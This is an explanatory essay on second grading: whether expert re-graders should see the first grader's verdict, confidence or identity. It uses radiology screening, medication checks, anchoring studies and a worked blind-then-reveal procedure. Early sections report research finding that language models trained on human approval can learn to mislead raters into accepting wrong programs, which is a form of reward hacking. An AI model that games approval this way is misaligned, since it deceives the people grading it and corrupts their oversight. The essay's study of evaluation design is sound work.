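# Do Expert Re-graders Follow the First Verdict, the Model's Confidence or the Model's Name?

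## Second grading and the cues a re-grader may see

In second grading, an expert grades work that somebody has already graded. Radiologists do this with breast X-rays, and researchers have tested on a large scale whether the second reader should know the first reader's decision. Teams that build or study language models do it with the models' answers. The expert can often see the earlier grade, and sometimes the first grader's confidence and identity. The question is whether seeing these cues changes the second grade, and whether the change does any harm.

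Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid computer science and engineering students to judge programs that a language model had written. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. One student wrote four tests, saw the program pass all four, and marked it correct with 100% confidence. The program was wrong and passed only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem.

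Suppose an experienced programmer grades the same program a second time, with the student's entry ("correct, 100%") at the top of the screen. Wen and colleagues had the full set of tests to check whether the program was correct, so they did not do this. But many tasks have no such tests, and the programmer's grade would be final. The programmer might read the code as if nobody had graded it, or might run two quick tests, see them pass, and agree with the student.

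The programmer in this example is a re-grader, an expert who grades an item that already has a grade. The student's "correct" is the first-round label. The gold label is the label that researchers treat as true when they score raters or models. If the re-grader's answer becomes the gold label, it also becomes the standard for judging the student, which is awkward if the student's label influenced that answer.

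The wrongful approval rate is the share of wrong model outputs that human raters accept as correct. Papers usually call it the human false positive rate. If a model writes 100 wrong programs and raters accept 30 of them, the rate is 30%. Gold labels determine which outputs count as wrong, so a label that mistakenly marks an accepted wrong output as correct lowers both the number of wrongful approvals and the total number of wrong outputs.

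A cue is any information about an item's earlier grading or its origin that is not part of the item. Three matter here:

- The verdict is what the first grader decided.
- The confidence is how sure the first grader claimed to be.
- The source is the person or system behind the output or behind the first verdict.

A re-grader can easily read too much into a stated confidence. Wen and colleagues offered their raters five levels from 0% to 100% and counted anything above 50% as approval. They set the bonuses to discourage raters from choosing 50%, and they warn against treating the answers as true probabilities. A re-grader who saw "100%" on the screen would not know any of this.

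Researchers can hide each cue separately. Wen and colleagues did not tell raters whether an output came from the model before or after the training under study. In *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026), three annotators relabelled 50 documents without seeing the existing labels or the confidence and reasoning attached to them. In *They Are Not the Same* (2026), a study of how texts explain emotions, annotators did not see the current label, where it came from, or what a language model had proposed. In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), the adjudicator records a judgement and then sees the earlier verdicts under the names Rater X and Rater Y, in random order, which hides the source of each verdict.

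### Why language models need a second grade

Developers train many language models on human approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets it out, people see two outputs, y₁ and y₂, for the same prompt x and pick the better one. A separate reward model r then learns to predict their picks:

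P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so a larger gap in reward means a more confident prediction. Developers then adjust the language model until its outputs score well with the reward model. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a model, so their choices are used instead, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this preference data a "proxy signal".

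Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that this procedure conflates: correctness, which the developers care about; the approval of people working under time pressure, who take shortcuts and miss subtle errors; and the reward model's imitation of that approval, which is what training increases. A model can therefore learn to win approval for wrong answers, and the approval figures alone would look like progress. To detect this, researchers need labels from people who had the time and skill to get the answer right. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people without a time limit determined each correct answer. Such gold labels are too expensive to collect for everything, so they usually cover only a sample.

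Researchers disagree about how often ordinary training has this effect. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* argues that the original study's training code cut off much of the text the model needed, and that this probably inflated the results. The post did not repeat the human grading. The student's mistake is possible either way, because a person can approve a wrong program however the model that wrote it was trained.

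### Anchoring, and what resembles it

The obvious worry about the programmer is anchoring, the pull of a judgement towards a value or verdict seen beforehand. The standard account, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), is that people often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, typically by too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

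This result is easy to interpret because the wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, so no one had a good reason to move towards it.

People can also generate their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. A re-grader also forms first impressions, so hiding the earlier verdict does not remove every anchor.

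The basic anchoring effect is solid. *Ok Google*, a paper on running experiments through virtual assistants, notes that the large replication project Many Labs 1 reproduced it. Unlike the wheel-of-fortune participants, a re-grader can inspect the item, but that may not help much. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* found anchoring even among people who had direct access to the information they needed. Telling people to ignore the anchor doesn't reliably remove the effect either, according to the research that *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* reviews. However, *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports a case where anchoring did not hold when decisions were real, and a second grade usually has consequences. These experiments make it plausible that an expert would drift towards a colleague's "correct",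 but they concern estimates of quantities and prices, so we can't infer from them how far.

Psychologists also disagree about the mechanism. *Anchoring Revisited* lists three explanations besides insufficient adjustment. Large numbers may bring other large numbers to mind. Participants may take the anchor as a hint, because they expect an experimenter to mention plausible values. Or they may test whether the anchor is the right answer and mostly recall information that fits it. This last explanation, selective accessibility, applies most naturally to a verdict: a programmer who sees "correct" would ask whether the program is correct and look for ways in which it works.

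If re-graders agree with the first verdict more often when they can see it, anchoring is one of several possible explanations.

Deference is one reason a re-grader may follow the first verdict, and it changes what they report without changing their judgement. The programmer privately thinks the program is wrong but writes "correct" anyway, because the first grader is senior or because disagreement leads to an argument.

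Moving towards the first verdict can also be reasonable updating rather than bias, because another person's opinion is evidence and ignoring it can be a mistake. Suppose that, after reading the code, the programmer puts the chance that it is wrong at 60%, which is odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Suppose also that the first grader approves 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. Learning that the first grader approved this program multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.90, which gives 0.5, or a one-in-three chance that the program is wrong. The programmer should now lean towards "correct".

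However, the calculation assumes that the two people make their mistakes independently, and both may well misjudge a program that is hard to read. It also requires the programmer to know that the first grader approves 30% of wrong programs, but the second grading may be meant to measure this wrongful approval rate. If the true rate were 90%, the approval would carry no information and the odds should stay at 1.5.

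A re-grader may also agree with the first grade because they look less carefully. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues, 2025) draws on a large labelling project in which experts reviewed other people's labels. It reports that reviewing can be almost as tedious as labelling, and that people avoid the effort when they can, which tends to produce agreement. This comes from experience managing the project, not from an experiment, but it is hard to doubt that it happens. Reduced effort is also hard to separate from anchoring. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an earlier experiment in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less from their starting point, though in its own test the grogginess of being woken at night did not make anchoring worse.

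An agreement rate can't separate these explanations, because each of them would reduce disagreement, but other measurements might. An anchored re-grader should move even towards a verdict they know is random. One who updates sensibly should ignore such a verdict, and should move further towards a reliable grader's verdict than towards a careless grader's. Deference should shrink when nobody will learn who disagreed, and a re-grader who searches less should spend less time or run fewer tests.

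Cues can also make a re-grader more likely to disagree with the first verdict. A re-grader who learns that a label came from a careless rater, or from a model they distrust, may look for faults and find some that aren't there. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues describe how a reviewer who checks one annotator's work in a single batch soon forms an opinion of that annotator, and may then overlook inaccurate labels or judge acceptable ones too harshly. Extra suspicion creates disagreements, which can mask copying in the totals.

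### Deciding the case and measuring the first grader

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the second grade. Sometimes the purpose is to make the best decision about a particular case, such as whether a woman should come back for further tests or whether a label should go into a dataset. Then only the accuracy of the final answer matters, so if seeing the first verdict makes re-graders right more often, they don't need to reach their answers independently. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues' review scheme, in which an expert looks at each label and either accepts it or sends it back, has this purpose.

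At other times, the purpose of second grading is to measure how often the first grader was wrong. A second grade influenced by the first will then make the first grader look more accurate than they are, so a procedure that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other.

A classifier's measured accuracy can depend considerably on how the second labels are produced. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that one automatic classifier's accuracy was 0.950 after a first round of adjudication that could detect errors in only one direction, 0.975 against a second annotator's labels alone, and 0.900 against a gold standard whose rules the researchers had fixed before seeing the labels. The first round of adjudication went against the classifier in none of thirteen cases. The researchers attribute this to the rule for selecting cases, so it is not evidence of anchoring. Still,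 the measured error rate rose from 5% after the first round to 10% against the gold standard, with no change to the classifier.

### The copying rate

To discuss the size of the effect it helps to have a number for it. The copying rate, written c, is the share of would-be disagreements with the first verdict that become agreements once the re-grader can see it. Suppose that blinded re-graders, who cannot see the first verdict, disagree with it on 40 items out of 100. Comparable re-graders who can see it disagree on 34 out of 100. Then

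c = (40 − 34) / 40 = 0.15

and 15% of the disagreements have disappeared.

The disagreement rate doesn't show which grader was right. Showing the verdict improved the final labels if the six lost disagreements were all mistakes by the re-grader, and made them worse if the re-grader was correcting first-grader errors in all six. Either way, someone who counts disagreements as first-grader errors will report 34 per 100 where a blinded count would have given 40.

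Any estimate of c from these counts is a net figure. If the visible verdict turned eight disagreements into agreements, while suspicion turned two agreements into disagreements, the totals would still be 40 and 34, but the true copying rate would be 8/40, or 0.20. Small studies also can't estimate c precisely. With 100 separate items in each group, the difference of six has a standard error of about seven, so it could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need roughly a thousand items per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold.

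Copying rates much higher than 0.15 are possible, at least for language models. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested such models as graders. The models corrected earlier errors in 21.62% of cases without the anchoring information and in 11.26% with it. The same arithmetic gives a copying rate of about 0.48 for those corrections. The test changed other details along with the prior label, so the label may not explain the whole drop, and results from language models don't show how a radiologist or a programmer would behave.

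Researchers disagree about when a re-grader should see the first verdict. Some say never, some say from the start, and others say only after the re-grader has committed to a grade.

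## The case for hiding the first verdict

Some people think a re-grader should never see the first verdict. They start from the claim that a second opinion is useful only if it avoids errors the first one made. If the programmer would miss every bug that the student missed, the second grade takes an expert's time and corrects nothing.

Daniel Kahneman, who ran the wheel-of-fortune experiment with Tversky, told Frueh (2022), in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that "the real deep principle of what we call decision hygiene is independence". Decision hygiene is his term for procedures that reduce unwanted variation between people's judgements. He gives the example of an investigator who wants witnesses not to have talked to each other. His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, quoted in *halo effect and decorrelating error* (2021), explains the principle with jars of pennies. Individuals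 guess the number of pennies badly, but the average of many guesses tends to be close because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. If people influence each other's guesses, their errors cancel less well, which has the same effect as asking fewer people.

A standard formula gives the precision lost when errors are correlated. If n guesses are equally noisy and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent guesses. If ten observers' errors correlate at 0.5, the average of their guesses is about as precise as the average of 1.8 independent ones.

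Hospital pharmacists and nurses apply the same principle when they check each other's work. *Independent Double Checks*, from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices, asks two people to check separately, "without knowing the results of their colleague". A nurse who holds up a syringe and says "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" has told the colleague what answer to expect.

### What a second reader adds

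Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and each of two readers finds 80 of the cancers. Either reader can recall a woman for further tests. If the second reader's misses are independent of the first's, the second reader finds 80% of the 20 cancers the first missed, which is 16, and together they find 96.

Now let the second reader see the word "normal" on those 20 cases. A blinded reader would have disagreed with 16 of the verdicts. If seeing them turns a quarter of these disagreements into agreements, the second reader catches only 12 and the pair finds 92. Four women go home with a cancer that a blinded reader would have caught. In general, where s is the share of cancers that each reader finds alone and c is the copying rate,

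share found = s + (1 − c) × s × (1 − s)

With c = 1, the second reader adds nothing.

Under this rule, copying a recall can't lose a cancer, because the first reader has already called the woman back. Copying can lose a cancer only when the first verdict is "normal", and it isn't clear that readers copy that verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found in English screening data that second readers followed visible recalls, but it found no such effect after a visible "normal". So the four lost cancers illustrate how copying could do harm and are not an estimate of how much it does.

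Real pairs of readers also fall short of 96 when the second reader is blinded, because a cancer that is hard for one reader to see is usually hard for the other. Suppose that 60 of the 100 cancers are obvious and every reader finds them, while the other 40 are faint and each reader has a 50% chance of finding each one. Each reader still finds 80 on average. But the first reader's misses are now all faint cancers, and the second reader catches half of them, so the pair finds 90. If detection chances vary between cancers but are the same for both readers, then

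share missed by both = (1 − s)² + variance of the detection chance

Here that is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. Hiding the verdict also helps less than before, because a copying rate of 0.25 now loses 2.5 cancers instead of 4.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations, each read by two radiologists who couldn't see each other's decisions. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers added 82. A separate check added 6, and another 162 came to light before the next screening round. The first readers had found 616 of 866, or 71%, and missed 250. If the second readers had been equally good and their misses unrelated to the first readers' misses, they would have caught about 178 of those 250, but they caught 82. We can't attribute the whole gap to shared mistakes, because some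 of the 162 later cancers may not have been visible on the original images, but blinded readers are still clearly far from independent.

David U's *Double-Checking* (2003), on medication safety, separates errors that arise in one person's mind, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that the task makes likely, such as misreading a badly printed decimal point. A second person will rarely make the same slip in arithmetic, but may well misread the same label. Pfeiffer (2020) adds that noise and shared cognitive biases can also mislead both checkers. Hiding the first result does not remove these shared causes of error.

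David U reprints an optimistic calculation in which pharmacists make errors in 5% of cases and checkers miss 5% of those errors, so only 0.25% of cases reach the patient with an error. The assumed 95% detection rate is open to doubt because one of the studies that ISMP cites for it used errors the researchers had planted, which may not occur where people naturally make mistakes. In a simulation that ISMP also lists, a double check caught every wrong vial but only 33% of wrong doses.

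### One radiologist repeating another's mistake

In a 1967 monograph on error in diagnostic radiology, Smith called the copied error the "alliterative error", after the repetition of a sound at the start of successive words. As Cooper and colleagues summarise it, one radiologist misses an abnormality, or makes too much of a harmless one, and the next radiologist reaches the same wrong conclusion. Smith thought this happened because radiologists read the earlier result before making up their own minds, and then tend to conform to their peer's view. He thought it could also happen when radiologists return to an image they have read before.

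The error Smith described can be a false alarm as well as a miss. Each report can pass it to the next, which is why *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, a review of veterinary imaging, counts it among the most dangerous types of error. According to Axis Imaging News' *Malpractice and Mammography*, the radiologist Leonard Berlin warned that colleagues who take a second look sometimes agree with the earlier reading whatever the image shows.

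*An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a patient whose round structure was clearly visible on three successive chest X-rays and was misread the same way each time. The report attributes the first error to simple misjudgement and says the second and third were more likely alliterative, meaning that the earlier report influenced the later reading. That is plausible, but a single case can't establish it. Three radiologists who had never seen each other's reports might all have dismissed the structure, for the same reason that blinded readers miss the same cancers. Distinguishing these explanations requires showing the earlier verdict to some experts and hiding it from others, as researchers have since done in a trial with dermatopathologists.

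### Why agreement stops being evidence

Researchers often report the rate at which two graders agree as a measure of reliability. This makes sense when the graders are blinded to each other's verdicts. They share only the item and their training, so a high rate of agreement suggests that something other than luck led them to the same answers. Those answers could still be wrong, since the same feature may have misled both graders. But if the second grader could see the first verdict, seeing it may have produced the agreement.

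Suppose two graders toss a coin for each item instead of looking at it. The second grader can see the first's verdict and, when their results differ, switches to it half the time. They would agree on 75% of items, compared with 50% if the first verdict were hidden.

Correcting for chance doesn't help. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

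which here comes to (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.5. Researchers conventionally call that moderate agreement, although neither grader has any skill. For these coin-tossers kappa is simply the copying rate.

Real graders do look at the items, so inflation accounts for only part of their agreement. In Cooper and colleagues' data, second readers agreed with 61.4% of the first readers' recalls when blinded and 67.0% when not, though the two figures come largely from different screening centres. The higher figure is not evidence of better reading.

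The same problem affects one of the older arguments against independent reading. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, describes how researchers at Britain's National Coal Board tried around 1960 to make readings of miners' chest X-rays more consistent. A doctor's second reading of a film was hard to keep independent of the first, because doctors remembered doubtful films even months later. The researchers then had readers discuss films together, which appeared to reduce inconsistencies more than separate readings did. But discussion makes people more consistent whether or not it makes them more accurate, so this result doesn't show that it improved diagnoses.

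### Scoring the first grader

The argument for hiding the first verdict is strongest when the second grade is meant to measure the first grader, because a second grade that partly copies the first can't be used as the gold label for scoring that grader.

Suppose that a re-grader would label every item correctly if blinded, and that the first grader is wrong on a share e of the items. With a visible verdict and a copying rate of c, the measured error rate is

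(1 − c) × e

If the re-grader copies every first verdict, the first grader appears perfect regardless of its actual accuracy. A larger sample only makes the wrong estimate more precise. The researcher could correct the measured error rate by dividing it by 1 − c, where c is the share of verdicts the re-grader copies, but the obvious way to measure c is to hide the first verdict from some of the re-graders.

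Copying can also put raters in the wrong order. Suppose a senior rater is wrong on 20% of items and a junior one on 15%. If re-graders suppress half of their disagreements with the senior rater but only a tenth of those with the junior, the measured error rates are 10% and 13.5%, and the senior rater wrongly appears more accurate. Unequal copying can also reverse a comparison between two models, or between the wrongful approval rates of two groups of raters.

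Blinding alone doesn't make the measurement correct. Suppose there are two possible labels, the first grader is wrong on 10% of items, a blinded re-grader is wrong on 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 14% of items, so counting every disagreement as a first-grader error overstates the true 10%. If the re-grader occasionally copied the first verdict, the figure could even land closer to 10% by accident. But a researcher can estimate a blinded re-grader's error rate, for instance with items whose answers are known, and adjust for it. If the re-grader sees the first verdict, their errors also depend on it, so the researcher would need a separate estimate for each kind of first verdict, and perhaps for each first grader.

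### The price of hiding it

The obvious drawback of hiding the first verdict is that the re-grader loses the evidence in it. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* notes that radiologists who don't consult earlier reports sometimes misdiagnose as a result.

Defenders of blinding can answer that the screening programme still has both verdicts. It can recall the woman if either reader says so, or send disagreements to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. Kahneman also told Frueh that beyond a certain point more information tends to lead people astray, because they give too much weight to details that don't matter. This is a good answer when the first grade is only a verdict. It is weaker when the first grader has also found something specific, such as the line of code with the bug, because a rule that only combines verdicts can't use that finding, so someone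 eventually has to look at it.

Blinding should also leave more disagreements, which take work to resolve. In Coolen and colleagues' programme, which recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, the second readers' 612 additional recalls led to 82 cancers and 530 false alarms. Most of that burden comes from having a second reader at all, but a programme that blinds its readers has to plan for it. Defenders of blinding reply that disagreements show which cases need another look. If a second reader copies a mistaken recall, there is no disagreement to arbitrate, and the woman goes for tests. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend blinding in programmes that arbitrate, though they acknowledge that their data are observational.

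Independent checking also takes extra staff and time. The biostatistician Yerushalmy proposed independent double reading of chest X-rays in 1950, arguing that a missed case costs far more than another reading. Lysen recounts that two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* in 1955 that their country still neglected it, and suspects that the extra workload was one reason. Hospitals still have this problem. On the children's wards in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, nurses lacked the people and time for independent checks, and signed for each other's work in a process that the researchers found "performative at best". *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse had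 influenced the second, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

ISMP recommends that hospitals do fewer checks, place them where a mistake would do the most harm, and do them properly. That seems right for hospitals, since a check that merely confirms a colleague's answer still takes up a second nurse's time, but it won't help a team that has to re-grade everything.

Advocates of independent checking are more confident than the direct evidence warrants. Kahneman admitted to Frueh that a fair amount of decision hygiene is speculative and that nobody has tested it. David U mentions an Australian study in which nurses who checked certain medicines alone reported about as many errors as nurses who checked in pairs. When a systematic review found little support for double checks, PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using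 Them* replied that most of the studies hadn't separated independent checks from those in which the first person had primed the second. That is a fair defence of independent checks, but studies that mix the two kinds can't show that independent checks work.

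## The case for showing the first verdict

People who want re-graders to see the first verdict can accept that it will influence the re-grading, because they think it should. A re-grader who ignores a competent colleague's conclusion will be wrong more often than one who uses it well. Many specialists who give second opinions on skin biopsies prefer to have the first report, according to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*.

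### When following the first verdict is correct

Suppose the same programmer, who puts the chance that the program is wrong at 60%, or odds of 1.5, sees the verdict of a better first grader, who approves 90% of correct programs and only 20% of wrong ones. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, this grader's approval multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, which gives 0.33. The chance that the program is wrong falls to 25%, so the programmer should now write "correct".

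Suppose a programmer thinks each of 100 programs is 60% likely to be wrong, and 60 of them are wrong. Without seeing the first grader's verdicts, the programmer calls all 100 wrong and gets 60 right. The first grader rejects 48 of the 60 wrong programs and approves 36 of the 40 correct ones, getting 84 right. A programmer who sees those verdicts and applies Bayes' rule agrees with all of them, because a rejection strengthens the programmer's suspicion and an approval outweighs it. That programmer also gets 84 right, 24 more than without the verdicts.

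An approval from this grader divides the odds that the program is wrong by 4.5, so a programmer who was more than 82% sure it was wrong before seeing the approval should stand by that judgment. A sensible re-grader therefore follows the first verdict more often when they are unsure more often, so a high copying rate on difficult items isn't proof of bias.

The same formula works with the records of real radiologists. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) analysed 275,900 screening cases from Britain and Hungary. In Leeds, the first readers recalled 81% of the women who had cancer and cleared 95% of those who did not. A recall from such a reader multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.81/0.05, or about 16, and a "normal" multiplies them by 0.19/0.95, or 0.2. A second reader who would otherwise put the chance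 of cancer at 10% should raise it to about 64% after seeing a recall, or lower it to about 2% after seeing a "normal".

A recall is thus stronger evidence than a "normal" verdict, which may partly explain why the second readers in Cooper and colleagues' data followed visible recalls but showed no such effect after a visible "normal".

### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation still depends on the programmer knowing how good the first grader is and on the two making their mistakes independently. If the programmer misjudges the first grader, seeing the verdict can make the re-grade less accurate. In the example, the programmer should switch to "correct" only if the first grader approves fewer than 60% of wrong programs. Suppose the programmer assumes 20% but the true figure is 70%. The first grader then gets only 54 of the 100 programs right, and so does the programmer, who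 still follows every verdict. Without seeing the verdicts, the programmer would have got 60 right. The more wrong programs the first grader approves, the more wrongful approvals a trusting re-grader will miss.

Independence here means that the first grader must approve 20% of the wrong programs that the programmer thinks are 60% likely to be wrong, and the rate for wrong programs in general may not apply to them. If these programs are confusing, and the first grader approves half of the wrong ones, the odds that the program is wrong only fall to 1.5 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.83, which is a 45% chance, against 25% in the original calculation. If the first grader's approval rests on the same two quick tests that the programmer ran, it adds no new evidence.

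In the Leeds figures, first readers' false alarms probably cluster on images that look suspicious to everybody, so a colleague's recall should multiply the odds by less than 16 when the image already worries the second reader. Sharma and colleagues also warn that historical records make human readers look more sensitive than they are, because the records leave out cancers that nobody found.

Even when both assumptions hold, the argument supports showing the verdict only when the purpose is to decide the case. The first grader made 16 mistakes in the original 100 programs, wrongly approving 12 and wrongly rejecting 4. The programmer who reasoned perfectly agreed with all 100 verdicts, so a researcher who counts disagreements would find no mistakes. A blinded programmer would have disagreed 48 times, which is also far from 16, but the researcher could adjust that count for the programmer's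 own errors.

The calculation also starts from the programmer's own 60%. Someone who reads "correct" before reading the code may never form an independent estimate. If the verdict has already shaped the estimate, adjusting for it counts the verdict twice.

Someone other than the re-grader can also make the adjustment. If the programmer records "60% wrong" while blinded, the team can combine that number with the first verdict using the same formula. The Bayesian argument therefore shows only that someone should use the first verdict, not that the re-grader should see it.

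### When the first grader gives a reason

The case for showing the first grade is stronger when the grade comes with a specific finding that someone has to check. According to the official guidance, *Breast screening*, a reader in England's breast screening programme who recommends further tests must record why, and all the readers share that record. Arbitrators, the third readers who settle disagreements, can also see the earlier opinions. Sharma and colleagues consider this an advantage and report that arbitrators performed better than second readers, though arbitrators also often spend longer on a case.

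Sometimes the expert's whole task is to check a proposed answer and the reason for it, so the answer has to be shown. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for experts who judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results. For each question on a standard checklist, a language model proposes an answer with an explanation and shows three passages from the trial report. The expert then accepts or changes the answer and the explanation.

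The experts did not accept everything the model proposed. Across 276 trials, they kept 57.6% of its answers and 71.3% of its explanations, and they rated 47 trials as high risk, compared with 101 for the model on its own. They reported spending the time they saved on finding and judging evidence. However, Chintalapati and colleagues did not measure whether this improved the assessments, and they acknowledge that seeing the model's answers may have influenced the experts. When they scored language models, they left these trials out and used another 245 that experts had assessed by hand. That seems the right way to treat labels that people made while seeing a suggested answer.

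The first grader's reasons help less when that grader has missed something. A recall can include a location on the image, but a "normal" usually comes without a location or an argument, and the same is true of the student's "correct, 100%". Showing the reasons therefore helps most with rejections, while the wrongful approval rate depends on approvals.

### Saving work

Showing the verdict can also save time, mainly by preventing disagreements. The evidence document for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) gives an average reading time of 33 to 48 seconds for a screening mammogram, which is less time than it takes to settle a disagreement.

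De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations at a Scottish centre where the second reader starts blinded but can open the first reader's opinion. They calculate that a pair of readers with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to a third reader than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. Kappa measures agreement, so this is nearly true by definition, but it gives a sense of scale. Sharma and colleagues assume that arbitration takes up to four times as long as an ordinary reading, so 36 arbitrations would take as long as 144 readings at most. Double reading of 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings, so the saving is at most about 7%, for a difference in agreement that is probably much larger than blinding alone would cause. The saving is also only worth having if the third reader would not have caught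 anything in those 36 cases.

A bigger number comes from Sharma and colleagues' simulation, in which an AI system replaced second readers who had been able to see the first opinion. The share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. It would be easy to read this as the price of independence. But at the British centres the AI correctly cleared only about 90% of women without cancer, compared with 95% to 97% for the first human readers, so its false alarms must account for part of the increase. (Several members of the team worked for the company that developed the system.)

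New readers may gain more from seeing the first verdict. In the Scottish data, second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did than with those who had less. Agreement also depended on who read first, so the pattern isn't just skilled readers agreeing with each other. Second readers could be updating sensibly, if more experienced readers are more accurate, or they could be deferring to seniority. De Vries and colleagues found no significant link between a pair's agreement and its cancer detection or recall rate, but they don't rule one out, because some pairs had read few cases and the data did not include cancers that appeared between screening rounds. They also couldn't tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

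They suggest that newly qualified readers could begin as unblinded second readers to learn from their colleagues, though they warn that seeing the first opinion may lower cancer detection. If a new reader mostly follows a senior colleague, the second reading is less likely to catch the colleague's mistakes, which is its purpose. England's software already lets trainees practise without using up the second reading, by entering results that don't count towards the outcome.

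Defenders of showing the first verdict can also appeal to accountability. Somebody has to take responsibility for the final result, and a re-grader who unknowingly overrules a colleague can't explain why the colleague was wrong. Under *Breast screening*, the second reader has to help sort finished cases into groups, including one for arbitration, which requires knowing whether the two readers disagreed. But the second reader could find this out after entering a verdict.

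### What official guidance recommends

Neither European nor English guidance currently recommends that screening programmes blind the second reader. Earlier European guidance did, as Cooper and colleagues note. The European Commission's 2019 document covers double reading "blinded or not" and makes no recommendation on blinding for routine screening. It suggests formal blinding only in research, to improve the evidence on whether two readers are better than one. As of July 2026, the Commission's recommendations still favoured double reading, with consensus or arbitration when readers disagree, and its screening recommendations didn't mention blinding.

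In England, two people must read every screening mammogram, but each screening service can choose in the national software whether to use blind reading. *Breast screening* (2023) says that "some" consider blind reading the best method, and cites Dutch evidence that it finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Its publication record shows a last update in September 2024, and none of the listed changes concerns blinding.

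Some programmes left the first verdict visible because hiding it was difficult, so it would be a mistake to treat this as official support for visible verdicts. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study from the last years of film, explains that full blinding would have been "too complex". Second readers instead tried not to look at the first opinion before they decided, and the Dutch programme planned to introduce blinded reading along with digital images. English services have had digital images for years, but many still use paper forms alongside the software, and the forms can reveal the first reader's result even when the service has selected blind reading.

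## The case for judging first and seeing the verdict afterwards

A re-grader can also grade the item without seeing the first verdict, then look at the verdict and decide whether to change the grade. The benefits of hiding the verdict and of showing it conflict only if the re-grader has to produce a single label.

Psychologists who study advice call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. After seeing an AI system's prediction with an explanation, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again. The difference between the two rounds shows how far the advice moved them.

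### The procedure

For the programmer who re-grades the student's work, it would go like this:

1. The team hides the cue. The programmer gets the problem and the code, but not the student's "correct, 100%".
2. The programmer records a verdict, a confidence and a reason, such as "wrong, 60%, crashes on an empty list". The software locks this entry.
3. The software shows the student's entry.
4. The programmer keeps the verdict or changes it, and gives a reason for any change, such as "the problem rules out empty lists".
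5. The team stores both labels.

The locked label, or blinded label, is the one to use for measuring how often the student was wrong, while the final label is for decisions about the program itself, such as whether to include it in a dataset. The final label can also serve as a gold label for scoring a rater whose verdicts the programmer never saw, although a rater who makes the same mistakes as the student will then score slightly too high.

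The reasons help the team judge the changes. The team can check a reason like "the problem rules out empty lists", but "the student seemed sure" gives them nothing to check and suggests that the change came from deference or anchoring.

The blinded label also lets researchers calculate a benchmark for the final decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's actual decisions with the best decisions anyone could make by combining those people's earlier predictions with the advice. That benchmark requires predictions made before people see the advice.

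### What the revisions show

Suppose the programmer re-grades 100 programs, and the team knows which verdicts are right because it has the full set of tests. Before the reveal, the programmer is right on 80 programs and the student on 78.

| Programmer before the reveal | Student | Programs | Verdicts the programmer changes | Programmer right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 66 | 0 | 66 |
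| Right | Wrong | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 11 | 83 |

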